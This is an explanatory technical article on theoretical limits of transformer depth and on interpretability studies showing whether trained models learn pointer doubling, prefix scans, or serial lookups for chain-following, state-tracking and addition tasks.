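The classification relies on an improved version of the first simulation theorem. Simulating machines with N^δ of memory now takes vectors of length N^(δ+ε) instead of roughly N^(4δ). In the earlier example with a million input words, simulating the 16-word machines takes vectors of about 60 numbers instead of more than a million, with ε = 0.1 and again ignoring constants. In exchange, the new theorem is less exact about the number of layers, which is proportional to the number of rounds R instead of exactly R + 1.

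The tasks within a family are about equally hard, because MPC machines can convert one into another in a constant number of rounds. The lower bound for connectivity therefore also applies to the other parallelizable tasks. If the cycle conjecture is true, they all need on the order of log N layers when the vectors are short, even with many blank tokens. The short-vector solutions for some of these tasks also use blank tokens.

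Some tasks beyond simple retrieval need less depth than that. Counting the triangles in a graph takes on the order of log log N layers, although dense graphs also require blank tokens. For a graph with a million vertices and edges, log₂ N is about 20 and log₂ log₂ N is a little over 4.

Longer vectors can reduce the number of layers needed. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues prove, without any unproved assumption, that a single layer can decide connectivity only if the vector length times the number of heads grows almost as fast as N. At length N, a single layer is enough in this model because one position can store the whole graph. But if the cycle conjecture is true, vectors of length N^0.9 still require on the order of log N layers, so lengthening the vectors saves at most a constant factor in layers until they can hold nearly the entire input.

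There is no proof that search tasks need longer vectors than connectivity, and in 2024 it was an open question whether blank tokens could make up for short vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's later construction shows that they can for directed reachability. Its vectors have a fixed length, and n³ blank tokens provide the rest of the space. The construction takes the graph as a full matrix instead of a list of edges, but blank tokens could probably hold the converted matrix too. The difference between the two families may therefore be mostly in where a transformer stores its intermediate results.

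### Whether the unproved assumptions still stand

Several of these bounds depend on statements that nobody had proved when the papers appeared. This matters more now because in autumn 2026 AI systems settled a series of famous questions in complexity theory, one of them against the common assumption.

The result closest to these classes is OpenAI's October proof that random choices give a processor with logarithmic memory no extra power. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists the proof. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the same blog, reports that OpenAI later released a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof doesn't settle whether L equals NL, because a randomised algorithm has to succeed on a large share of its random choices, while an NL algorithm needs only one successful series of guesses.

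In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains this as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The theorem is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1, whose circuits work on bits. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't separate TC0 from NC1 either, because all the classes from TC0 to TC1 lie inside P.

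The surprising result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. None of the bounds on transformer depth uses the hypothesis, but its refutation is still a reason to trust widely believed assumptions a little less. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP result raised it to 96%.

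As of early December 2026, no one appears to have proved or refuted the three assumptions behind the depth bounds and the graph-task families. The assumptions support different conclusions, so much of the theory would still hold if one were refuted.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument that state tracking needs growing depth would fail. Transformers of fixed depth might then be able to track state at any input length, though it would still have to be proved that they can do what the circuits do. The argument about directed reachability would still hold, because it depends only on the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from NL.

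If L equalled NL, one could convert directed reachability into undirected connectivity, and the two harder families of graph tasks would largely merge, at least for transformers with enough blank tokens. The lower bounds on depth would all still hold.

The cycle conjecture matters most for predicting what models learn because it alone gives a rate at which depth must grow. If someone found an MPC algorithm that distinguishes one cycle from two in log log N rounds, the simulation theorem would, under the right limits on memory, turn it into a transformer with about that many layers. Doubling would then no longer take the fewest rounds, and anyone looking for it inside trained models might be looking for the wrong algorithm.

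Proving the conjecture would be a major result, because it would also prove that NC1 differs from L. Telling one ring from two is in L, but if it takes log N rounds, it can't be in NC1, because the machines can evaluate any NC1 circuit in a constant number of rounds. A circuit of depth c log₂ n can be cut into c/δ slabs of depth δ log₂ n, which the machines evaluate in order. Each gate has at most two inputs, so each output of a slab depends on at most n^δ values from the slab before, few enough for one machine. The number of slabs doesn't depend on n. A proof of the conjecture would also show, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer of fixed depth can't decide connectivity on graphs of every size.

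Some limits don't depend on any of this. Two examples are the bound for a single layer and the theorem in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* about applying functions in sequence.

### The best possible weights and the trained ones

All these theorems are about the best weights a transformer could have, and Sanford and colleagues leave open how training might find them. The lower bounds apply to trained models too, but they only rule out shallow models that are right on every input. A model that relies on a heuristic can score well on most graphs with fewer layers than the bound requires. So a shallow model that does surprisingly well on random graphs doesn't contradict the theorem, and it hasn't necessarily found a faster algorithm.

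The amount of training data also matters, but the theorems don't account for it. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues trained a transformer with 60 million weights to decide whether graphs are connected, and compared it with graph neural networks. The transformer has the theoretical advantage on this task, but after 1,000 training examples its accuracy was 92.9%, slightly below the best graph network's 94.0%. After 100,000 examples, the transformer reached 98.0% and the same graph network reached 94.4%.

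## Pointer doubling in models trained to follow chains

Following a chain is about the simplest task that a serial solution and pointer doubling handle differently, so it is a natural test of the parallel-algorithm prediction on trained models. Of three studies that examined the internals of such models, one found something close to doubling and the other two found mostly serial lookups. The models in the two serial studies had enough layers to take one hop at a time, so their results need not contradict the first.

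### The k-hop task

In the task that Sanford and colleagues used, each position points to whatever followed the previous occurrence of its own letter, and the model has to give the letter reached after k hops. In symbols, a hop from position i of the string X leads to

find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ.

If the letter hasn't occurred before, the chain ends and the answer is blank.

The last letter of the string bcabacbaca is an a at position 10. The previous a is at position 8, so the first hop leads to position 9, which holds c. The previous c is at position 6, so the second hop leads to position 7, which holds b. The next three hops lead to the a at position 5, the b at position 4 and the c at position 2. This is the first c in the string, so the chain ends there.

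A masked transformer can follow all these chains at once by doubling. The first layer copies letters, the second finds the one-hop pointers, and each later layer doubles the distance they cover.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | c | a | b | a | c | b | a | c | a |
| Pointer after layer 2 (one hop) | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
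| Pointer after layer 3 (two hops) | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Pointer after layer 4 (four hops) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 |

After the fourth layer, position 10 points to position 4, which holds b, the correct four-hop answer.

Sanford and colleagues' theorem gives ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for any k, with one head per layer and vectors whose length doesn't grow with the string. This matches the table when k is a power of two. For other values of k, the theorem gives fewer layers than doubling by plain pointer lookup, which needs at least ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2. For example, the theorem allows three hops in three layers, but the pointers in the table cover only two hops by then.

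### Capacity with two to six layers

The models were small masked transformers of the GPT-2 design, with four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Each input began with a random k from 0 to 16, followed by 99 random letters from an alphabet of four, never the same letter twice in a row. The models had to give the k-hop answer at every position. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new strings per step. All the training ran on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

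The table shows the largest k that models of each depth handled reliably, alongside three predictions of that value. A serial solution also needs the first layer to copy letters, so it can make L − 1 hops with L layers.

| Layers | Serial solution | Plain doubling | Theorem's formula | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | about 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 | about 8 |
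| 6 | 5 | 16 | 31 | 16, the most tested |

Sanford and colleagues say the threshold exactly matches their formula, but their own numbers fit plain doubling better. The three-layer model kept its error below 1% only for one and two hops, and the error rose quickly after that. This supports the parallel-algorithm prediction, because plain doubling, the simple textbook method, predicts the trained models' capacity more closely than the theorem does. Only the models with four or more layers provide evidence against a serial solution, since the predictions for serial lookup and plain doubling are the same up to three layers.

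When Sanford and colleagues doubled both the number of heads and the length of the vectors, capacity rose by about as much as when they added a layer. Plain pointer doubling doesn't predict this, because extra heads can't fetch a pointer that no position has computed yet.

They suggest that the models exploit the small alphabet and the short strings. A rough calculation supports this. In these strings a letter recurs after four places on average, so a hop leads back about three places, and 16 hops lead back about 48. A position that has copied the last ten letters into its vector could work out about three hops in its feed-forward network, without looking up any pointers. Wider vectors can hold more copied letters. Capacity measured on short strings with few letters may therefore include some hops that the model computes without doubling.

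The models did almost as well when trained on a fixed set of 3,000 strings as when trained on new strings at every step. With 1,000 strings, they failed on most values of k, and the deeper models did better than the shallower ones on short chains, such as those with three hops.

### Recurrent networks on the same task

For a string of N letters, a recurrent network provably needs either k layers or vectors of at least about N/k⁶ numbers. Intuitively, this is because the network reads from left to right, but the hops lead from right to left. By the time it reaches the last letter and can determine where the chain begins, it has already passed every letter the chain visits and can use only what it kept in its state. Each further layer amounts to another pass over the string. Sanford and colleagues' proof uses a known result about players who each hold part of a chain and can exchange only short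 messages.

The theorem also covers newer designs such as Mamba, which run as recurrent networks when they generate text. Similar limits apply to some approximations of attention that take less computation. A one-layer transformer that uses a chain of thought must write at least k steps, unless its vectors are very long.

These limits only matter for very long strings with large alphabets. With ten hops, k⁶ is a million, so the bound reaches 1,000 numbers only when the string has about a billion letters, ignoring constant factors. The experiment's strings use only four different letters, so a single recurrent layer could in principle do the whole task. For each of the four, it would store the letter that followed its latest occurrence and the answers for 1 to 15 hops from the position of that following letter, which takes 64 entries in total. When the next letter arrives, the network looks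 up that letter's list, which contains the new position's answers for 1 to 16 hops.

The experiment shows that transformers can learn to follow chains in few layers, but results on strings like these can't show that transformers have an advantage over recurrent networks.

### Attention maps in the trained models

If a model uses doubling, its second layer should attend one hop back, where it finds the first pointer. The third layer should also attend one hop back, because it has to read the pointer stored there. The distance should then double with each layer, so a six-layer model would attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back in layers two to six.

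In the six-layer model, on one string with k = 16, Sanford and colleagues found heads that attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. They compare these distances with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the lengths of the pointers each layer should produce. The distances are closer to those at which the layers have to read, differing only in the fifth layer, where the head attends three hops back instead of four. This difference matters because a position three hops back that stores a four-hop pointer leads to the seventh hop, not the eighth. Another of that layer's heads, or information about nearby letters, has to supply the missing hop.

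The results for the four-layer model are clearer. On ten strings with k = 4, its second and third layers both had heads that attended one hop back, and its fourth layer had one that attended two hops back, as doubling requires. When k was 16, a head in the second layer still attended one hop back, but no head in the later layers matched any number of hops well. The model got 61% of the letters wrong, somewhat better than the 75% expected from guessing randomly among four letters.

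The six-layer model's method also varied with the number of hops, k. One head in its last layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back, depending on k. The textbook algorithm doesn't need this, because its pointers always grow in the same way and the choice of when to jump happens only at the question's position. A trained model that has k as input from the start can use a different route for each k and still finish within six layers. It may be more accurate to say that these models learned to combine longer and longer pointers than that they learned a particular textbook algorithm.

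All of this evidence comes from attention maps. An activation patch could test whether the model uses the longer pointers. The test would patch the position four hops from the start of a 16-hop chain. It would replace that position's activations after the fourth layer with those from a string in which its four-hop pointer leads to a different position. If the model uses doubling, the position at the start of the chain should copy the changed pointer in the fifth layer, and the model's answer should change. A serial model uses only one-hop pointers, so changing a four-hop pointer should not affect its answer.

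### Two hops can't separate the algorithms

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found the opposite. They trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences of five chains, each with two links, such as A→B and B→C. Links from different chains could be interleaved, and the names changed from one sequence to the next. At the end of the sequence, the model received the name that started one chain and had to give the name that ended it.

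For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five chain ends. The last position averaged all the names that came after an arrow and subtracted the names that came before one. B came after one arrow and before another, so it cancelled out, while C remained. As a result, the model gave the correct end about the same probability as each of the four wrong ones.

After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The attention maps now showed a serial lookup:

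1. In the first layer, every name after an arrow copied the name before it.
2. In the second, the question's position matched A with the copy stored at B, and fetched B.
3. In the third, it matched B with the copy stored at C, and fetched C.

Doubling could also have solved the task. In the second layer, the position holding C would look up B and copy A from it, so that C's position stores the name two links back. In the third layer, the question's position would match A directly with C. Guo and colleagues call this solution theoretically optimal in number of layers, and take the result as a sign that transformers tend to learn the serial method even for the simplest chains.

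At two hops both methods take three layers, so doubling had no advantage. Serial lookup needs k + 1 layers for k hops, and the methods differ in depth only on longer chains. The smallest useful test of a three-layer model would use three hops, because a serial solution would need a fourth layer. With doubling, the question's position moves from A to B in the second layer, while the last name, D, can store B, which is two links back. The third layer then joins the two halves of the chain.

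The study also includes a small mathematical model of training, which might have explained the preference but doesn't. It has only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, one for the strength of each lookup. If S(u) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M), where M stands for the number of competing positions, the attention on the right position in each layer is

w₁ = S(α), w₂ = S(βw₁), w₃ = S(γw₁w₂).

All three numbers start at zero. The second lookup depends on the first, and the third depends on both, so strengthening any one of them does little at first. In simulations, the error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped suddenly as all three numbers grew together. The simulations showed no early period of guessing because the model leaves out the guessing method. Guo and colleagues conclude that the guessing method causes the slow first phase and the serial lookup causes the sudden jump.

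The same model can describe doubling, and the equations are identical. The position holding C finds B through the name it copied in the first layer, again with match strength βw₁. It then copies A, which B stores with weight w₁, and keeps it with weight w₁w₂. The question's position therefore matches it with strength γw₁w₂. So the model explains why learning is sudden, but it would predict the same jump for doubling and gives no reason to expect one solution over the other.

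The guessing phase might explain this. While the model is guessing, the second layer's only head collects earlier names at each name that follows an arrow. Doubling would have to reuse that head at those positions, which would disrupt the guessing before it brought any benefit. Serial lookup uses the second layer at the question's position, where the guessing method doesn't seem to need it. If this explanation is right, giving each layer a second head should make doubling more common.

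Guo and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a 2023 language model, guessed among chain ends until they trained it on this kind of problem. But *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that newer models can do two and three hops without writing out steps.

### Looking up variables in short programs

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses longer chains and a much deeper model. Each program has 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and a last line naming the variable whose value the model must find. Finding that value takes one to four hops, and the other assignments are distractions. The model has 12 layers and was trained on 450,000 programs.

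The model first learned a heuristic. After about 1,200 steps, its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56%, mainly because it gave the number on the second line of the program if there was one, and otherwise the number on the first line. This works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top. The model relied on these rules until at least step 14,000. It later learned to follow the chains, and by the end of training it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

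To see how the finished model did this, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They made a second version of each program with a different number at the start of the chain, and copied activations from that run into the original run. Wherever a patch changed the answer to the new number, the patched activations carried that number.

In the example, the number moves from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the last line. Heads in layers 6 and 7 carry out the first hop, heads in layers 7 to 9 carry out the second and third, and heads in layer 11 move the result to the position where the model gives its answer.

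This solution is serial, but it differs from the one Guo and colleagues found. The number moves forward along the chain, rather than the question's position following the chain backward. Each line gets the value of its own variable from an earlier line. Many positions contribute, as in a parallel algorithm, but the number still advances only one hop at a time.

The heuristic also remained in the finished model. When the number was on the first line, the model usually moved it straight to the end of the program in the first layer, even if the chain had several hops. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method developed on top of the early heuristics and overrides them only when necessary. A single model can therefore use different algorithms for different inputs.

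The evidence for serial lookup is weakest on the longest chains, where it matters most. In four-hop programs, the number could be traced only as far as the second position in the chain, because changing the activations at later positions did not change the answer. This could happen if the model skipped some links at the question's position, as doubling allows. It could also happen if the number reached the end by several routes, since changing one of them might not change the answer.

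This kind of patching also can't detect the early rounds of doubling, because it changes only the number. A position that has replaced its pointer with a longer one but hasn't yet reached the number looks the same in both runs. Finding longer pointers would require changing a link in the middle of the chain, for example by making z depend on another variable with a different value, and checking which positions change before the number reaches them.

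### Whether answers at every position bring out doubling

The k-hop models had to give an answer at every position, while the other two tasks require only one answer, at the end. This might matter because doubling is a small change from serial lookup when every position has to give an answer. In a serial solution, a position that has followed two hops reads the one-hop pointer at the place it has reached, which brings it to three. If that place has already computed its own two-hop pointer, reading this one instead brings it to four. When only the last position has to give an answer, the training signal for computing longer pointers reaches the other positions only through the last position's lookups.

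Answering everywhere also provides far more practice. A single string of 99 letters can yield dozens of answers instead of one.

The results so far, however, suggest that this isn't enough.

| Models | Hops | Layers | Layers needed for serial lookup | Answers required | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues, new strings | up to 16 | 6 | 17 | at every position | close to doubling |
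| Sanford and colleagues, 1,000 strings | 3 | 6 | 4 | at every position | apparently serial |
| Guo and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 3 | at the end | serial |
| Wu and colleagues | up to 4 | 12 | about 5 | at the end | mostly serial |

The six-layer model trained on 1,000 strings was also trained to answer at every position, so training this way doesn't guarantee doubling. It was trained on very little data and failed on long chains, so it may never have needed a faster method.

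In all four results, models learned doubling only when they had too few layers for a serial solution. Otherwise, they learned something serial or close to it. If the shortage of layers explains this pattern, that would weaken the idea that a transformer learns the algorithm with the fewest rounds. Perhaps training results in any algorithm that fits into the available layers, and in doubling only when the serial one is too long. However, the four results differ in too many other ways to establish this.

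A direct test would train four-layer models on four-hop chains, which are one hop too long for a serial solution. Half the models would have to answer at every position and the other half only at the last. If both groups learned doubling, the shortage of layers would be enough by itself to cause it. If only the first group did, the extra answers would matter too. Both groups should see the same mixture of shorter chains, because Wang and colleagues proved for a related task that such a mixture can make a long chain much easier to learn. Repeating the test with eight layers would show whether models still learn doubling when they have enough layers for the serial solution.

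## Prefix scans in models trained to track state

The models that followed short chains often had enough layers to take one hop at a time. State-tracking tasks can be too long for that. Researchers trained 12-layer transformers to follow 100 changes in a row, far too many to handle one per layer, and found that the models used scans, as predicted from parallel algorithm design. One of the tasks can also be solved by a much shallower algorithm, but they found no model that used it.

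### Shuffling three objects

Three objects start in the order ABC. The shuffle "swap" exchanges the first two objects, and "rotate" moves the first object to the end. The sequence swap, rotate, rotate, swap, rotate produces the orders BAC, ACB, CBA, BCA and CAB. A model trained on this task reads the shuffles and has to give the current order after each one.

Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. The third and fourth in the example, "rotate, swap", exchange the first and last objects, whatever the order was before, while "swap, rotate" would exchange the last two. Three objects have six possible orders, so there are only six different shuffles, and merging any two gives one of the six. This makes the task a prefix computation, like merging the lamp commands.

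S3 is the group of six shuffles of three objects, and S5 is the group of 120 shuffles of five objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in the class NC1 reduces to composing a sequence of shuffles of five objects, which makes S5 a hard test case for state tracking in general.

### Counting instead of scanning

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track any finite automaton over T steps with on the order of log T layers, by merging neighbouring steps as a scan does. A finite automaton is a system with a fixed number of states, in which the current state and the input symbol determine the next state. In the paper's title, "shortcut" means any solution with far fewer layers than steps, including an exact one.

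Tracking the state of many systems, including the three objects, takes only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. After an odd number of swaps, a rotation has the opposite effect, so a model can add 1 for each rotation that follows an even number of swaps and subtract 1 for each of the others. The rotations in the example contribute −1, −1 and +1, for a total of −1. The sequence contains two swaps, an even number, so the final order is ABC rotated once backwards, which is CAB. In principle, two layers are enough for a sequence of any length. Attention can count the earlier swaps in the first layer and add up the signed rotations in the second, while the feed-forward networks take the remainders after division by 2 and by 3.

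Liu and colleagues' general theorem uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 result that every finite automaton can be split into simple components. If these are all counters and memory cells, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. That number may still be large, since the theorem's bound grows with Q² log Q for Q states, which is about 93 for six states before any constant factor. For S5 and other systems that don't split into only counters and memory cells, no fixed number of layers works at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

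Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers to give the state of an automaton at every position in random sequences of 100 symbols. They tested 19 automata, and for each one, at least one depth gave more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the best of 20 training runs on four of the automata, and how many positions a scan would get right if its window only doubled with each layer.

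| System | States | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning and flipping a square | 8 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three objects (S3) | 6 | 27.2% | 47.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five objects, half of the shuffles (A5) | 60 | 23.1% | 32.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Five objects, all shuffles (S5) | 120 | 11.8% | 14.6% | 28.4% | 51.8% | 99.3% |
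| Positions covered by plain doubling | | 4 | 8 | 64 | 100 | 100 |

The two-layer result for the square is hard to explain with a scan. To cover 100 moves in two layers, each layer would have to merge about ten pieces, and the second would have to handle about a billion (8¹⁰) combinations. The counting algorithm also works for a square, using remainders after division by 4, and needs exactly two layers. Counting is therefore the more likely explanation, although the median two-layer model reached only 63.6%.

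The models did worse than plain doubling on S5, which has no known counting solution. If a model gets every state right up to some position and guesses after that, 28.4% accuracy means six layers covered about 28 shuffles, instead of the 64 that doubling would cover. This may reflect difficult training more than a limit on depth, since A5 also has no known counting solution but needed far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues didn't try to distinguish fixed from logarithmic depth, and they examined only a few models internally.

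Behavioural evidence of counting did appear in the simplest system, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s differed from the half used in training, and it was lowest for counts that were rare in training. A model that counts the 1s and learns separately for each count whether it is odd would fail this way.

### What each algorithm should look like inside

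The most detailed study of model internals is by Li and colleagues. They generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles for S3 and another million for S5, and kept 10% for analysis. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and had to give the current order after every shuffle. With 100 shuffles per sequence, the models can't memorise the answers to whole sequences.

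Their main test uses pairs of sequences that differ only in the first shuffle. It replaces one sequence's activations after a chosen layer with the other's, starting from the first position, and measures how many positions the patch must cover before the model switches to the other sequence's final order.

With eight shuffles, a serial solution moves the running result one position to the right per layer, so the patch has to cover 2, 3 and 4 positions after layers one, two and three. In a scan, the effect of the first shuffle reaches position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three, so the patch has to double in length each round. With the counting algorithm, patching one position is enough before the counting begins, but a few layers later the patch has to cover the whole sequence.

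| Candidate | Positions to patch | Final orders a probe can read | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | one more per layer | one more step per layer | with the order, if at all |
| Fixed depth | one, then suddenly all | all, from an early layer | all, from an early layer |
| Scan | doubles per layer | length doubles per layer | with the order, if at all |
| Parity, then scan | suddenly all for parity, doubling for the rest | length doubles per layer | all, from an early layer |

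A shuffle's parity is whether it amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. Adding up the parities of all the shuffles gives the parity of the final order, which rules out half the possible orders. The fourth candidate computes this parity first, then uses a scan to choose among the remaining orders. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for such an algorithm.

### A scan, sometimes with parity first

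For both S3 and S5, every model whose mechanism could be identified matched one of the last two rows, and patching and probing always agreed on which row. Some models learned different algorithms even though they differed only in the order of their training examples.

In the models that computed parity first, patching often restored only half of the original answer's score. The patched model then gave an order of the wrong parity. When the two sequences had the same final parity, this half-restored region disappeared and the pattern looked like an ordinary scan. Probes on S3 fit this too, assigning the correct order a probability of one third by about the second layer. Knowing only the parity would give the same probability, because it narrows the six possible orders to three.

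Attention maps provide a third kind of evidence. On S3, one head in a parity model attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only a scan, the highest percentage for any head was 3%. The scan models had tree-shaped attention patterns, in which successive layers read from positions increasingly far apart.

The models without the parity step usually generalized better to sequences longer than those in training, but every model's accuracy fell steeply beyond some length. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it has to learn to merge shuffles separately for each round, and training on sequences of 100 doesn't include the merges a longer scan would need. The architecture of Yau and colleagues has the scan built in and uses the same learned merging function throughout. In some of their experiments,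 it handled longer sequences better than both transformers and recurrent networks.

### Which scan the models learned

Li and colleagues give Hillis and Steele's scan, whose windows double in size with each layer, as their candidate. However, their signatures don't distinguish it from the fastest version of Ladner and Fischer's scan when the number of shuffles is a power of two. In both scans, a probe should be able to read the order after the first 2, 4 and 8 shuffles in successive layers, and for a sequence of eight shuffles the final position takes part in the same merges.

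At other lengths the patching test gives different results. With 100 shuffles, the patch would have to cover these positions:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis and Steele | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| Ladner and Fischer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 |

In Hillis and Steele's scan, the windows are measured back from the end of the sequence. After five rounds, the final position depends on the windows that end at 100, 68, 36 and 4, so the first shuffle affects it only through position 4. In Ladner and Fischer's scan, the blocks start at the beginning and their ends move steadily to the right.

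Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and the learned patterns may not match either version exactly. They found redundant and crossing links in the attention trees, and suspect that these come from several overlapping trees, since every position has to produce its own answer. The evidence therefore supports the general claim that the models merge over windows that grow roughly exponentially, but not that they use a specific textbook scan.

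### The shallow solution that no model showed

Parallel algorithm design predicts that transformers will learn a scan for S5, because no fixed-depth algorithm is known. For S3, the counting algorithm needs about two layers, while a scan of 100 shuffles takes seven rounds. If transformers learned the algorithm with the fewest rounds, they should count when trained on S3. Li and colleagues looked for the signature of a fixed-depth solution in their S3 models and didn't find it.

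The parity models computed parity in a few early layers, which is the first step of the counting algorithm. They could then have used parity to give each rotation its sign, but they used a scan for the rest of the problem.

One possible reason is that they had more layers than they needed. Seven rounds fit in twelve layers, so training didn't have to produce a shallower solution. In the chain-following experiments, too, models seemed to learn doubling only when a serial solution didn't fit. The table of accuracies also supports this explanation, since the two-layer models that tracked the square had too few layers for a scan and probably counted. On S3, Liu and colleagues' best five-layer models reached 100% accuracy, although plain doubling covers only 32 positions in five layers. Those models may have counted, or merged more than two pieces per layer. Patching them would directly test whether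 models learn the shallower solution when they are short of layers.

### What tipped the choice

Whether a model computed parity first depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the plain scan and the parity version, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had been pretrained and the parity version otherwise.

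Li and colleagues could also steer models towards either algorithm by training them on a preliminary task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity version, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the plain scan. New models always learned the plain scan if they were first trained to predict the next word in artificial documents. The words in these documents were the six S3 shuffles, and each document mixed a few "topics" that made different words more likely. Documents of uniformly random shuffles didn't have this effect, so the statistics of the documents mattered, but it isn't clear why they led models to the plain scan.

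A model's errors after 10,000 training steps were enough to classify it. Models that went on to learn the parity version first got the parity right across all 100 positions and only then began to get the full order right. In the others, parity and order improved together, over increasingly long sequences. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them had no obvious effect on which version a model learned. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the plain scan and three learned the parity version.

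### A lookup table or a scan

The two eight-layer models described at the start combined six rotations and flips of a triangle. These moves form the same system as S3, because each one rearranges the triangle's three corners. The models differed in their training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The model that learned a mostly serial solution was trained only on errors in the final answer until it was fully accurate, then on errors at every token. The other was trained on errors at every token from the start, and no standard transformer trained that way learned the serial solution.

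Here, training on every token meant predicting the next token of the input, which was often a random move, rather than giving the current order after each move, as in the experiments with 100 shuffles. The positions between moves were therefore used for an unrelated task, while the answer-only loss left them available to hold intermediate results. This may be why the answer-only loss favoured the serial solution, although the outcome still varied with the random starting weights.

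Some evidence supports the experimenter's conclusion that the faster model memorised its 46,656 answers and didn't learn a scan. A scan would produce the order after two moves and after four, and the experimenter looked for both but found neither. However, the experimenter read the activations through the model's own output layer, which detects a result only if the model stores it in the same form as its answers. A separately trained probe could find results stored in other forms.

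The erasure test also leaves open whether the faster model uses a scan. The model kept its accuracy, but for the later moves the experimenter erased activations too late to disrupt a scan, which would already have read them.

A simpler test would be to withhold some of the 46,656 sequences from training. A scan should still solve them, even though a lookup table would have no entries for them. Testing on sequences of twelve moves would also work, since a table would need about 2.2 billion entries to cover them.

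### Carrying as a prefix computation

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and send a carry to the left. The tens add up to 9, so they send a carry only if they receive one. A column that adds up to 8 or less never sends one. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* calls these three cases generate, propagate and kill, and merges them over longer and longer stretches of digits. When two neighbouring stretches merge, the result is the left stretch's case, unless that case is propagate, in which case the result is the right stretch's case.

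This merging is associative, so a scan can find every carry. *BROAD* (2026), a paper on arithmetic inside memory chips, describes a circuit that does this, the Kogge–Stone adder. It takes log₂ n rounds and has the same pattern of connections as Hillis and Steele's scan.

A transformer can do better here too. Whether a column receives a carry depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. One layer can add the digits in each column and a second can find that column, so two layers are enough in principle for numbers of any length.

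Small trained models do something close to a prefix scan. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer models on three-digit addition. The first layer sorted the columns by whether their digits summed to less than 9, exactly 9, or 10 or more. In the second layer, attention determined which columns needed a carry and the feed-forward network added it. When Kruthoff disabled the feed-forward network, most answers that needed a carry were too low by one. Three digits are too few to tell whether the models used a scan or a single lookup.

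*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer model handles the digits in parallel but fails on a rare case, a carry that passes through several columns. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained larger models with many more examples of these carries. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions, including some that handled 13-digit numbers.

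Quirke and colleagues describe the learned algorithm in terms of three values (carry, no carry and uncertain) and the merging rule above. But their addition models had only two layers. If the first layer adds the digits in each column, only one round of pairwise merging remains, which covers two columns. A carry can cascade through 13 columns and change the first digit the model writes, so the second layer must then combine many columns at once. They found that the answer digit switches abruptly as the incoming carry signal changes gradually. This fits either a lookup of the deciding column or a weighted sum followed by a threshold. They didn't establish that any single head selects the deciding column.

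Models trained on ordinary text used a cruder method. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on three-digit sums. While the models produced the hundreds digit, a probe read the units digit of the answer correctly less than 24% of the time. The models seemed to look only one column ahead and to guess when that column added up to 9.

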